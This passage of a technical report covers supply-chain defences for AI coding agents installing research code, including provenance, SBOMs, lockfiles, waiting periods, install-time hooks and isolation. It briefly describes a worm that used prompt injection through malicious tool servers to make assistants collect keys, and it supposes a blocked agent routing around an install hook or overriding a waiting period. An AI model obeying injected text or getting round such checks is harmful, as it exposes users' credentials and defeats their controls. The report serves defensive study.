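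A policy is a rule about which provenance to accept, such as only that from a particular repository, workflow and branch. TanStack's malicious versions would have satisfied such a rule, but a policy that allowed only the main branch would have rejected the Red Hat npm packages compromised a few weeks later. Proulx (2026) explains that npm's trusted publishing accepted the right workflow filename on any branch, and that those packages' attestations correctly recorded a throwaway branch that nobody checked.

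According to SLSA, an alert on releases from failed workflow runs would have revealed the TanStack attack within minutes. Both runs that published the malicious versions failed because the project's own tests caught a problem, but the packages were already out. Standard provenance tools don't check whether a run succeeded, and an attack that lets the run succeed would not trigger the alert.

In an independent rebuild, someone outside the project builds the package from the same source, without using the project's build system, and compares the result with the published file. TanStack's malicious versions would have differed from a clean rebuild. The comparison works only if two honest builds produce identical files, which is hard to achieve for research code that compiles components for a specific graphics processor and PyTorch version. Rebuilding also can't detect malicious code in the source,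 since both copies would contain it.

Later in May, npm added staged publishing, which might have stopped the attack. A project can let its workflow submit a version but not release it. A maintainer then has to approve the release with two-factor login, and the workflow's identity token can't approve it. Since September, maintainers have had to wait for a malware scan to finish, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). But staged publishing is optional, and it depends on maintainers, who can be fooled. Adventures in Nodeland, a developer's newsletter, describes a campaign that tried to get the maintainers of heavily used packages to install fake review software.

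### Trust in an abandoned name

In October 2026 the security company Bloom Security disclosed that outsiders could have published new versions of more than 1,500 npm packages through trusted publishing, without stealing anything. npm had recorded each trusted repository by its name and ignored the permanent number that GitHub assigns. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, someone else could sometimes register the old name and gain the right to publish the package. The new version would have carried a valid attestation that listed the attacker's repository under the old name.

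The packages were less widely used than their number suggests, with more than a million downloads a month in total, or roughly 700 each on average. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that the flaw affected only repositories that had never published a version of the package to npm. Bloom tested the attack on its own packages and doesn't know whether anyone used it against others.

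GitHub, which owns npm, told Zorz that it had validated the report and shipped fixes. A trusted-publishing arrangement now expires 48 hours after its creation unless the project uses it to publish something. According to npm's documentation, the first successful release ties the arrangement to the repository's permanent identity, which matches Bloom's account of the weakness. In its statement, GitHub didn't confirm the count of 1,500 or say whether arrangements used to publish before October have this protection, although Bloom's description implies that they do.

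The fix took almost four months. Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June and says six follow-up messages went unanswered after 8 July. GitHub already knew about this kind of weakness. In April, GitHub (2026) had announced that it would add permanent numbers to the identity tokens that workflows use to log in to cloud services, because otherwise a new owner of a recycled name could gain access.

*npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that Bloom blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the affected packages. The package was open to takeover, but nothing suggests anyone had taken it over.

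### Agents rarely look at the evidence

These defences all assume that someone reads the evidence before installing. In a September 2026 audit, Shan tested whether agents do this with research software, having preregistered the hypotheses, projects and scoring rules in a public archive before the first trial.

Shan randomly selected six real projects, three from supercomputing and three from quantum computing, from those that met screening rules. Each project had nine versions: one unchanged, seven with added evidence of origin, and one that reproduced conflicts in the project's own metadata. In two of the seven, the signer was not the one the project declared, as might happen with a forged release.

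The main study used three models, each in two harnesses, one of which asked for approval before every command. The agents had to install the project. Container logs recorded which files they opened, regardless of what the agents said afterwards, and opening the README didn't count.

| What the project copy contained | Trials | Agent opened the evidence before deciding |
|---|---|---|
| No added evidence | 384 | 0 |
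| SBOM | 192 | 1 |
| Signed release, declared signer | 192 | 0 |
| Signed release, wrong signer | 192 | 1 |
| Attestation, declared signer | 192 | 4 |
| Attestation, wrong signer | 192 | 0 |
| Statement of official channels | 192 | 2 |
| All four kinds of evidence | 192 | 0 |
| Conflicting metadata | 192 | 1 |

Agents opened a piece of evidence before deciding in 9 of the 1,920 trials (0.5%), and they then installed the project in six of those nine. The forged signatures made no difference because no agent in any trial ran a command to verify a signature or attestation.

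Shan singles out the attestation as the only evidence with a rate clearly above that of the unchanged projects, but the paper's 95% ranges overlap slightly (0.8 to 5.2% against 0 to 1.0%). At least seven of the nine trials also came from one project, faasm, which lacks the usual Python packaging files. Agents may have explored it more simply because they couldn't see how to install it.

A smaller supplement tested three stronger models on two of the nine versions, the unchanged project and the one with all four kinds of evidence:

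| Model | Trials | Opened evidence before deciding | Average cost per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 1,200 | 0 | Free to run locally |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 360 | 0 | $0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 360 | 9 | $0.10 |
| Kimi K2.6 (supplement) | 72 | 1 | $0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (supplement) | 72 | 0 | $0.07 |
| Claude Fable 5 (supplement) | 50 | 0 | $1.00 |

Paying for a more capable model did not lead to verification. Fable declined to install in 6 of its 50 trials, compared with 4 of 360 for Sonnet, but Shan counts refusing without opening the evidence as caution, not verification.

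### How much the audit shows

The overall rate of 0.5% depends heavily on the mix of models. Qwen, a small model that runs on a laptop, accounts for 1,200 of the 1,920 trials and took about two steps per trial, so it hardly looked at the projects. Sonnet's rate of 2.5% better represents the agents people pay for, but it is still very low.

The set-up gave agents little reason to verify anything. They installed from a local copy of the project that they already had, but the signatures covered an archive of the same code, so a valid signature would not have proved that the local copy was genuine. An agent downloading a release from a stranger has more to gain from checking and might behave differently.

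The containers also had no network access and only the basic tools for installing Python packages, so an agent could not have consulted Sigstore's public log or downloaded a missing verification program. This weakens the finding that no agent ran a verification command, though the logs would have recorded failed attempts and contained none. Without a package index, 1,214 of the 1,779 installation commands failed, mostly because dependencies were unavailable. Shan scored the decision to install, so these failures don't affect the main result.

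In the harness that required approval, a script granted all 4,498 requests. The comparison therefore tests whether an approval step makes an agent more careful, which it didn't. It doesn't test whether a person would have stopped anything. Shan also used one fixed prompt that didn't mention verification. Bagmar and Saraf's agents became much better at spotting untrusted sources once the prompt mentioned that risk, and agents might likewise check signatures more often if the prompt mentioned them.

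The results for frontier models are the least certain. Fable's trials stopped early when the study reached its $100 spending limit, and a result of 0 in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. Still, none of these limitations suggests that agents routinely verify what they install, and six models from five developers almost never did so unprompted.

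### Who has to do the checking

Shan concludes that the harness should run the verification itself, and the evidence supports this. Bloom estimates that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine, not counting dependencies, and few people would compare that many attestations by hand. Bloom sells security products and has an incentive to overestimate, but comparing even a tenth as many would be tedious.

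The harness, or the installer it calls, needs rules that the agent can't change. For each important package, a laboratory could record the expected repository, workflow and branch, and block any version that doesn't match. It could also block a version without an attestation if earlier versions had one. These rules would catch a direct upload with a stolen token, or a release from an unexpected branch, as in the Red Hat case. The laboratory would have to update them when a project legitimately moves. SLSA suggests that a trusted verifier could check the attestations once and publish a signed summary, which would spare each laboratory most of the work.

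Checking attestations at installation would not have caught TanStack's malicious versions, because the attestations were correct. Only the project and its build platform could have prevented those attestations, by isolating builds and requiring a maintainer to approve each release. The registry has to make sure that the identity it trusts still belongs to the same owner.

Most research repositories have no signatures or build provenance for the harness to verify. Refusing all unsigned code would have excluded at least 27 of the 30 projects in Shan's survey. A laboratory can reasonably require provenance for the large shared libraries that many papers depend on, but it has to treat each paper's own code as unverified.

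## Software bills of materials

An attestation records where a single file came from, but a laboratory also needs to know which files it has. A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. It can help a laboratory find every machine that installed a malicious package, provided the list matches what is on those machines.

### What the list contains

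Suppose a small research project uses the package `numpy` and an evaluation library called `eval-kit`, which in turn uses LiteLLM. A simplified SBOM might look like this (`eval-kit`, the suppliers' names and the shortened hashes are invented):

| Component | Version | Supplier | Hash | Needed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `paper-code` | 1.0 | A university laboratory | `a41c…` | |
| `numpy` | 2.2.0 | NumPy team | `77e0…` | `paper-code` |
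| `eval-kit` | 0.4.1 | Example Tools | `3f9b…` | `paper-code` |
| `litellm` | 1.82.8 | LiteLLM | `c85d…` | `eval-kit` |

The last column records the relationships between components. The project requires `numpy` and `eval-kit` directly, so they are top-level dependencies. LiteLLM is a transitive dependency, meaning that another package requires it. If a private server and a public registry hold different files under the same name and version, the hash can distinguish them.

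The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. Both can identify each component by a package URL, such as `pkg:pypi/litellm@1.82.8`, which programs use to look the component up in a vulnerability database.

### Before and after an incident

LiteLLM 1.82.8 was one of the two malicious versions on PyPI in March 2026. Once the attack is public, a laboratory that has saved an accurate SBOM for every run can search them for that version's package URL to find out whether and where its agents installed it. The search also finds runs in which LiteLLM was installed as a dependency of `eval-kit`.

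An SBOM doesn't normally list which machine the software ran on or which credentials it could reach, so the laboratory has to store those details with the SBOM. If a package turns out to be malicious, the laboratory can then replace only the exposed keys. Without such records, it would have to replace the keys for every run that might have installed the package.

An SBOM can prevent an installation only if another program compares it with a policy or a list of known threats and stops the installer when it finds a problem. A list of known threats would not have caught version 1.82.8 at first, because PyPI received its first report more than an hour after that version appeared. A policy could have stopped it sooner, for example by requiring approval for any version missing from the project's last approved SBOM, but that rule would also delay every legitimate update.

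The comparison has to be automatic, because Shan's agents almost never opened an SBOM before installing, even when the project's README linked to it.

### Generators disagree

Most SBOMs come from generators, programs that read a project's files and identify the software it uses. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, ran six generators on 3,287 GitHub repositories in October 2024, then repeated the test a year later with newer versions. On average, two generators agreed on only 10.1% of the packages in a Python project in 2024 and 8.4% in 2025.

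Updating a generator also changed its results. For Python, the new versions agreed with the old ones on an average of 47% of packages. A laboratory that compares an old SBOM with a new one may therefore see large differences even if the project hasn't changed.

Some pairs of tools agree much more closely. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) tested four generators on 10,000 popular repositories in ten programming languages. Of all the Python components that GitHub's or Microsoft's generator listed, 58% appeared in both tools' SBOMs, ignoring versions. This comparison covers only the two tools with the most complete entries and pools all projects, so large ones count for more.

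### What they miss in Python

Two generators can agree and both be wrong. To measure accuracy, Bhuiyan and colleagues installed 200 of the Python projects in fresh environments and used pip to list everything that arrived, with exact versions. They then compared each generator's SBOM with that list:

| Generator | Installed packages it found | Listed packages that were really there | Right version, among those found | Found with the right version |
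|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft SBOM Tool | 66.4% | 44.4% | 69.8% | about 46% |
| GitHub | 57.3% | 33.7% | 21.6% | about 12% |
| Syft | 34.1% | 13.2% | 31.0% | about 11% |
| Trivy | 32.3% | 20.3% | 27.4% | about 9% |

The last column is the product of the first and third percentages, and is approximate because both are averages across projects. If LiteLLM were a typical package, a search for version 1.82.8 would miss more than half of the affected projects even with the best of these generators.

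The test was difficult because the generators had only the repository from which to predict what pip would install. If a project accepts version 1.0 or later of a package, a generator that reports this range is correct about the project, but the test counts the range as an error. GitHub's SBOMs also include the ready-made steps in a project's automated workflows, which pip never installs, so some of the apparent errors may come from a difference in scope. Syft and Trivy can also scan a finished container, where they would probably do much better.

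GitHub's generator did far better with JavaScript, finding 86.7% of packages and giving the right version for 90.4% of those. But this result mainly shows how much a lockfile helps, because all the JavaScript projects in the test had lockfiles, and Bhuiyan and colleagues took the correct answers from those same files.

Many Python projects don't record dependency versions at all. In the GitHub SBOMs, Bhuiyan and colleagues found 9,575 entries for PyPI packages with no version. In 62% of these cases, the project's `requirements.txt` named the package without a version. The other 38% were not in that file. Some may have been listed in another file, and others only imported in the code.

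When a package has no version, GitHub's generator also omits that package's dependencies. If the example project listed `eval-kit` without a version, its GitHub SBOM would not include LiteLLM.

Missing version numbers also make vulnerability searches less useful. Bhuiyan and colleagues looked up `setuptools`, a common Python build tool, in a public vulnerability database. A search for version 77.0.3 returned two vulnerabilities, but a search without a version returned six, and the user would not know which applied.

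Some generators fill in missing versions by looking them up on PyPI. Wang and colleagues warn that this can give false confidence, because the developers never chose the version in the SBOM. Generators can also miss packages when a project lists them in an unusual file, such as `install.txt`, or when the import name differs from the package name. In a separate test on 100 Python projects, the best generator found 58.5% of the packages and produced valid SBOMs for only 36 projects.

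Compiled code is harder to list. A Python wheel can contain compiled libraries from other projects, but pip lists only the wheel's own name and version. The list that Bhuiyan and colleagues treated as correct would therefore miss those libraries too.

SBOM generators that read only a project's files also have trouble with anything a program fetches while running, such as model weights. *SBOM Generation Tools in the Python Ecosystem* (2024) cites an earlier study that found low accuracy when software loaded its dependencies dynamically. That study tested five tools on a single Java project, so it is only weak evidence about Python research code.

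### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials extends the software bill of materials to cover a trained model. It can list the base model that the publisher started from, the training datasets, and the weight files with their hashes. It can also record the licence and known limitations.

If a model's bill of materials names the base model, a user can compare the original chat template with the one in the download. Hashes let the user check that the downloaded weights are the ones listed, although an attacker who controls the whole repository can change both the weights and the hashes. If someone later discovers poisoned data in a dataset, the list of dataset names could help a laboratory find its affected models. None of these entries would reveal an undiscovered backdoor.

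Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an OWASP tool to generate AI bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool scores each one out of 100, and the mean score was 54.3. No model scored below 46.6, because the tool can fill in basics such as the model's name and download address for any repository. The average model's documentation therefore added only about eight points to that minimum.

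| Information in the list | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.7% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Link to a paper | 13.5% |
| Meaningful description | 0.2% |

Models from research projects may be somewhat better documented. Of the models that linked to a paper, 65% named a dataset, compared with 35% of the others.

Some of the gaps probably come from the tool rather than the publishers. None of the 97,940 lists gave the model's intended use, although this is a standard part of a model card, the publisher's description of a model. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may affect which fields appear.

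The score is also a poor guide to security. The fields that Erfan and colleagues counted do not include the base model or the hashes of the weights, so a model could score well without the two entries that would help most in spotting a tampered copy. They describe another tool, AIBoMGen, that creates a signed list during training, with hashes and details of the datasets and software environment. This is more reliable than reconstructing the list from a web page later, but the publisher has to use the tool when training the model.

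### What the law requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format. The SBOM must cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies". Manufacturers must include it in their technical documentation but don't have to publish it.

This duty had not taken effect as of December 2026. Most of the law applies from 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* adds that the law will generally cover products already on the market by then only if someone substantially modifies them later. Since 11 September 2026, however, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

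The law covers free and open-source software only when someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity. Its recitals, which guide its interpretation, say that neither a project's funding source nor a regular release schedule makes it commercial. People who contribute code to a project they aren't responsible for are also exempt. Organisations, including some foundations, that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use have lighter duties than manufacturers. In July 2026 the European Commission published non-binding guidance that also places freely available, non-commercial software generally outside the law's scope, according to Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source*.

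Most code that researchers publish with a paper will therefore not need an SBOM under this law. A company that built a product on the example project would need one, but it could meet the minimum by listing `numpy` and `eval-kit`. LiteLLM is a transitive dependency, so the company could leave it out.

In the United States, an executive order of May 2021 made SBOMs part of federal software procurement. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration set out seven minimum fields, which do not include a hash: the supplier, the component's name, its version, another unique identifier, its relationships to other components, the SBOM's author and the time of its creation. None of the 10,000 GitHub SBOMs that Bhuiyan and colleagues examined met this standard, because GitHub never includes the supplier. Researchers measure SBOMs against these 2021 documents, but the documents are not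 a guide to what federal agencies require in 2026.

### A record of each run

Even a perfect SBOM published with a paper describes only the software the researchers used. An agent that sets up the project later may install newer versions or add packages to fix errors, so every run needs a new record. Jha and colleagues note that autonomous agents can change dependencies without human review. For example, an SBOM published in 2025 can't show that an agent installed LiteLLM 1.82.8 in March 2026.

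The simplest method is to install the project and then use pip to list the installed packages, as Bhuiyan and colleagues did to check the generators. `pip freeze` produces this list in seconds, with exact versions. For many projects, it would be much better than a list generated from the repository.

A package list made only at the end of a run can miss the package that caused the damage, because the agent may have removed it after hitting an error, or the harness may have restored an earlier snapshot. `pip freeze` also leaves out system software, JavaScript packages, model weights and scripts that the agent downloaded directly.

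Listing the installed packages from inside the environment can be risky too. `pip freeze` starts Python, and the malware in LiteLLM 1.82.8 ran every time Python started. Malicious code with the agent's access could also alter the list before anyone saved it.

The harness should therefore build the record from outside as the run proceeds. A server that handles all the agent's downloads could log each file's address, hash and arrival time, including files the agent later deletes. The harness could add the commit of each cloned repository, the machine used, and the credentials available to the run. At the end, a scanner outside the container could list the installed packages without running the container's own Python.

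Repeating an experiment requires the final list, which describes the environment that produced the result. The download log is the better place to search after an attack, because it shows what could have run during the task. Both have to be stored outside the container, since the harness may delete it as soon as the task ends.

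## Version pins, waiting periods and checks before installation

A download log helps a laboratory only after a malicious package has arrived, so keeping the package out requires a check before any of its code runs. The installer can reject files that aren't on a list of exact files to accept, or releases younger than a set minimum age. A separate program in the harness can also inspect the agent's command before the installer starts.

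### Lockfiles and hashes

A lockfile lists the exact version, and often a hash, of every package a project needs, including packages that other packages depend on. The installer stops if a downloaded file's hash doesn't match the listed one. A project that had locked a safe version of LiteLLM before the March attack would have kept installing that version during the attack.

The hash matters because one version number can cover several files, such as builds for different systems or a different file on a second index. PyPI doesn't count the output of `pip freeze` as a lockfile because it lists versions without hashes. Tools such as uv and Pipenv do create lockfiles, and pip has an experimental command that does the same. When Willison tried the command on two packages, it produced a 519-line file, which few people would check by hand.

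A lockfile offers limited protection the first time an agent installs a paper's code. If the repository doesn't include one, the agent has nothing to compare the downloaded files with. It can create a lockfile, but that would record whatever the registry supplied that day, including any malware. If the repository does include one, the hashes confirm only that the agent is getting the files the authors chose, and a malicious author can list the hash of a malicious package.

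Pinning only the packages a project names directly protects it much less than a full lockfile. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated how the dependencies of npm projects would have changed over 12 months. Pinning direct dependencies didn't reduce exposure to malicious updates, and it increased exposure in projects with 498 or more total dependencies, which made up 26% of the GitHub repositories in the study. The paper attributes the increase to the way npm chooses versions. An exact pin can prevent npm from sharing one copy of a package among everything that needs it, and npm then installs extra copies. Pip installs only one version of each package in an environment, so the increase may not occur in Python.

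Pins also preserve known vulnerabilities until someone updates them.

He et al. estimate that pinning dependencies in 100 carefully chosen packages would reduce the average spread of a malicious update across npm by nearly 30%. npm doesn't let packages pass their complete lists of pinned dependencies on to users, but if it did, the reduction could reach 75%.

### Waiting periods

An installer with a waiting period skips any version that has been on the registry for less than a set time and picks an older one. In the Telnyx attack, the malicious versions were online for 3 hours and 42 minutes before PyPI quarantined the project, so an installer with a three-day wait would have skipped them. If the malware had gone unnoticed for four days, the same installer would have accepted it on the fourth day.

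The following table applies three waiting periods to real cases:

| Malicious upload | Time before discovery or removal | 24-hour wait | Three-day wait | Seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 h 32 min | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Telnyx, March 2026 | 3 h 42 min | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Ultralytics, first version, December 2024 | About 12 hours | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
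| `torchtriton`, December 2022 | Up to five days | Lets it through | Lets it through | Blocks it |
| A package that stole Amazon cloud credentials | More than three years | Lets it through | Lets it through | Lets it through |

The last package was on PyPI from March 2021 until researchers discovered it in November 2024, and it had 37,100 downloads, according to *CHASE* (2026).

*Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites a review of ten attacks, eight of which lasted less than a week. The reviewer, William Woodruff, was an early advocate of waiting periods. Reviews like his can include only attacks that someone noticed, so they probably make waiting look somewhat more effective than it is.

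GitHub set a default wait of three days for Dependabot, its service for proposing dependency updates. Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security* quotes GitHub's reasoning that three days outlasts most attacks without delaying updates longer than necessary. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular repositories had adopted a wait by the end of April 2026, before GitHub introduced this default. Among the settings with a general delay, 64% used seven days. A warning from a security checking tool prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions made purely for security. One such tool, zizmor, warns by default about any wait under seven days, which may partly explain why that choice was so common.

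Dependabot's wait doesn't apply when an agent runs pip itself. The agent's installer needs its own waiting-period setting, which pip, uv and Poetry now support. Conda, which many scientists use, had no such setting when Nesbitt last updated the survey. Mamba, a compatible alternative, added one in August 2026. npm's wait is off by default, while pnpm, another JavaScript installer, has enforced a 24-hour wait since April, according to the blogger Robert.

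PyPI recommends setting the wait for the whole machine, because a setting in one project doesn't cover installations outside it. Even then, a single command-line option overrides the wait in pip or uv. An agent that can't find the version it needs might treat that option as a routine fix for the error. A package server can enforce the delay more reliably. Nesbitt describes gem.coop, a server for Ruby packages with an optional address that holds back new packages for 48 hours.

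Pip and uv also accept a fixed date instead of a number of days, which suits paper reproduction. If a paper's code came out in June 2024, the agent can tell the installer to ignore everything uploaded after that month. This brings the software closer to what the authors used and excludes malicious releases from every later takeover, including LiteLLM's. It also excludes two years of security fixes, so the code should run on an isolated machine.

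### Late fixes and free riders

Waiting periods delay security fixes along with everything else. Dependabot avoids this by exempting security updates. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the wait automatically when the installed version has a known vulnerability. With pip or uv, someone has to make the exception manually. The delay rarely matters when an agent reproduces a paper, because the authors used versions that existed at the time. But a paper published this week may need a package its authors have just released, and the laboratory would then have to exempt that package by name.

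Another objection is that waiting works only if other people don't wait. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, argues that people who wait use everyone else as unpaid testers, who discover malware by becoming its victims. The LiteLLM attack supports this argument, since an engineer reported the malware after it crashed a laptop. If everyone had waited three days, they might have discovered the malware three days later, and waiting would have gained them nothing.

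But scanners can find malware before it has any victims. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a scanner that examined 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. Each day it found about 2.5 malicious packages and raised two false alarms, few enough for a person to review. This weakens Paterson's objection but doesn't fully answer it, because most malware on PyPI comes in new packages, and catching those doesn't show that a scanner would catch a malicious update to an established one.

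Paterson proposes that registries hold every new release for a few days before distributing it, as the Linux distribution Debian does for 2 to 10 days. Scanners could examine the release during the delay, and maintainers would get a warning about any release they hadn't made. This would also protect agents whose users had never configured a delay themselves. The registry would have to decide which urgent fixes could skip the delay, and attackers would try to get their releases treated as urgent.

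### New registry rules in 2026

Since July 2026, PyPI has refused new files for releases more than 14 days old. Previously, someone with a stolen publishing token could add a malicious file to a release that had been safe for years. A project that pinned the version without a hash might then have installed that file.

*Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (PyPI, 2026) reports that PyPI staff know of no attack that added files to an old release. They also found that the rule would inconvenience few projects, since only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had added a file for Python 3.14 to a release more than 14 days old. PyPI warns users not to rely on the rule yet, because no standard defines when a release is closed and no tool can check it. Hashes are therefore still necessary. The rule also doesn't stop attackers from publishing new versions, as they did in the LiteLLM and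 Telnyx takeovers.

npm made a larger change in the same month. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that npm 12 no longer runs dependencies' installation scripts unless the user allows them. It also refuses dependencies that come directly from a Git repository or another web address. According to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), the restriction on scripts includes the automatic compilation of native code. Some popular packages have legitimate installation scripts, and these will not run until someone approves them.

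The npm change leaves two gaps for an agent working in a stranger's repository. Robert points out that npm still runs the project's own scripts, which the stranger wrote. npm also stores the list of approved packages in the project's `package.json`, so the repository may already contain approvals when the agent clones it.

Python has no equivalent default. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports that 94.4% of the malicious PyPI packages it analysed attacked during installation and 4.2% when a program imported them. Preventing packages from running code during installation would stop most of this malware, at least until attackers adapted. It would not have stopped the LiteLLM or Telnyx malware, which ran after installation. A laboratory can get part of the benefit by having pip accept only wheels, but packages available only as source code would then fail to install.

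PyPI also responds faster to reports of malware than it used to. Administrators once had to delete a project, which is hard to undo. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes a reversible alternative that hides the project from installers and stops its owner from changing it. Administrators quarantined about 140 projects between August and December 2024 and restored only one of them.

PyPI had only one full-time security employee at the time, so it planned to automate the process. One idea was to quarantine a project after two reports, at least one of them from a trusted researcher. A later version of this system quarantined Telnyx. The system depends on reports, so it can't protect people who install a package before anyone reports it. A quarantine also hides the project's safe versions, so an agent setting up a repository would get an error and might look for the package elsewhere.

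### Routes the new rules don't cover

The security company Intel 471 reviewed ten months of supply-chain attacks up to June 2026. According to Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Attackers Are Targeting AI Coding Tools* (2026), Intel 471 expects the new controls to make installation scripts and stolen tokens less reliable for attackers. But it found that attackers were already trying other ways to get their code to run:

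- In May, malware in the npm package `node-ipc` ran only when an application loaded the package.
- In June, malware in several hijacked npm packages ran when someone opened the package's folder as a trusted project in a code editor.
- Also in June, a campaign called Miasma ran its malware while npm compiled native code.
- In February, a worm called SANDWORM_MODE added malicious tool servers to the settings of Claude Desktop, Cursor and Windsurf. It then used prompt injection to make the AI assistants collect keys.

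npm 12 has since blocked automatic compilation, the method used by Miasma. All four cases happened before npm 12 came out, so they don't show that attackers changed their methods in response to it. They do show that attackers already had alternatives. The MemOS malware of September, which ran only during ordinary use, fits Intel 471's forecast.

The attack on assistants' settings is especially relevant to agents because a malicious package has to run only once to add a tool server, which the harness may then start in every later session. Removing the package would leave that server in place, so anyone cleaning up also has to check the harness's settings.

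### A check before the install command

Many harnesses let users add a hook, a program that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as before each command. The hook can block the command, and the model then receives the hook's message instead of the command's output.

Bagmar and Saraf wrote a hook for Claude Code in about 400 lines of Python. It reads each `pip install` command and applies seven checks:

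| Check | What it flags |
|---|---|
| Name | A name one small change away from that of a popular package |
| Existence | A name that isn't on PyPI |
| Age | A package first published less than 30 days ago |
| Source | Any index other than PyPI and its test server |
| Requirements files | Other indexes and vulnerable versions listed inside them |
| Configuration | A command that gives pip a different settings file |
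| Version | A pinned version with a known vulnerability that a later release fixes |

If any check finds a problem, the hook blocks the command and sends the reasons to the agent. The hook caught 10 of the 11 scenarios that Bagmar and Saraf tried, missing only the error message that recommended the wrong package.

To estimate false alarms, Bagmar and Saraf ran the name and source checks on the 1,000 most-downloaded PyPI packages. The hook flagged five, including `tomli`, which is one letter longer than `toml`. The false-alarm rate would probably be much higher for research code. The hook's list of trusted sources doesn't include PyTorch's index, so the hook would block many ordinary GPU installations. The version check would also stop an agent from installing many of the old releases that papers pin. A lab could add PyTorch's index to the list and have the version check warn instead of block.

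The score of 10 out of 11 is also optimistic, because Bagmar and Saraf tested the hook on the attacks they had built it to catch. The hook checks only `pip install` and uv's equivalent. uv also has a command that installs everything a project lists without naming any package, and the hook lets that command through. If an agent runs a build command that calls pip, the hook as described would not examine the installation. Bagmar and Saraf recommend that a production version check the final list of packages the installer has chosen.

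The hook would not have caught the malicious LiteLLM releases during the first hour either. The name and index were correct, the package was years old, and no database listed the new versions as dangerous. The age check uses the date a package first appeared, so an established package still passes after an attacker takes it over. A waiting period fills this gap by checking the age of each version.

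### YUL and the newest version

YUL, the program from Sharma and colleagues that blocks invented package names, also checks versions. It intercepts any install command that specifies a version, and any change the agent makes to a dependency file before the harness saves it. YUL then looks up the newest release in the registry. If the agent has chosen an older one, YUL blocks the command or change and gives the agent the newer version number so it can try again.

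Sharma and colleagues also ran their 60 tasks, across six package systems, with YUL turned on. Each agent attempted every task three times. Claude Opus 5.5 began with an outdated version in 42 valid runs, and YUL led it to the newest version in 39 of them (93%). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash began with an outdated version in 54 valid runs, and YUL led it to the newest in 52 (96%). Of the 96 runs that began with an outdated version, 58 involved GitHub Actions and 28 involved Maven, a Java system. None involved Python or npm, because neither agent chose an outdated version there, so the results are only weak evidence about Python research code.

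In two of the five failures, DeepSeek treated YUL's correction as unreliable. In two others, Opus had put the dependency in a part of the file that YUL doesn't read. In the fifth, Opus kept an older version for compatibility. YUL also can't fully read a `setup.py` file that builds its dependency list when it runs.

YUL's central rule conflicts with waiting periods. During the LiteLLM attack, the newest release was malicious, so YUL would have rejected the safe version and directed the agent to install the malicious one. Sharma and colleagues, however, count waiting periods among the causes of outdated software. Waiting is the better rule for an agent reproducing a paper, since the paper's results depend on old versions anyway. For new software, YUL could require the newest version that is at least three days old, although Sharma and colleagues did not test this.

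### Package firewalls

A package firewall wraps the installer and compares each requested package with a database of known malware. Sharma and colleagues name Socket Firewall and Aikido Safe Chain as examples but did not test them. A firewall needs no judgement from the agent and should raise few false alarms if the database is accurate. But it can block only malware that someone has already identified, and identifying the malware in LiteLLM took more than an hour. A firewall therefore works well with a waiting period, which gives researchers time to add new malware to the database.

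### Where fixed rules fail

A hook makes the same decision whenever it gets the same command and data. A model may fail to use knowledge it has, as with the known-vulnerable versions that Bagmar and Saraf's agents always installed. The hook caught the same fault because it looks up every pinned version.

Text in a repository can also lead a model to skip a check, but a hook runs regardless of that text. Sharma and colleagues told Claude Code to add a package that didn't exist and not to look it up in the registry. Claude followed the instructions, but YUL ran its own lookup and blocked the change.

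Fixed rules fail when the answer depends on context. Bagmar and Saraf's hook missed one scenario, in which the error message recommended a real PyPI package with no obvious fault. The agents usually noticed that the package wasn't in the project's dependency list. Opus in Claude Code caught every scenario except the vulnerable versions, so Opus and the hook together would have covered all 11.

A blocked agent may also look for another way to finish the task. If a hook stops `pip install`, the agent could clone the package's repository and run the code from there, which none of the seven checks covers. A clear message from the hook reduces this risk. It should explain that the block is a rule the user set, give the reason, and tell the agent to stop and report if no approved version will work.

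## Isolating the agent from credentials and networks

No check before installation catches everything, so a laboratory should assume that some malicious code will eventually run, and should ask what that code could reach. Isolation limits the files, credentials and network addresses a program can access, even if nobody has recognised the program as malicious.

### Layers of isolation

Isolation starts with a fresh container or virtual machine, which the harness creates for each task and deletes afterwards. Deleting it removes malware that sets itself up to run again later, as the malware in LiteLLM did, but the attacker still has any keys the malware has already sent.

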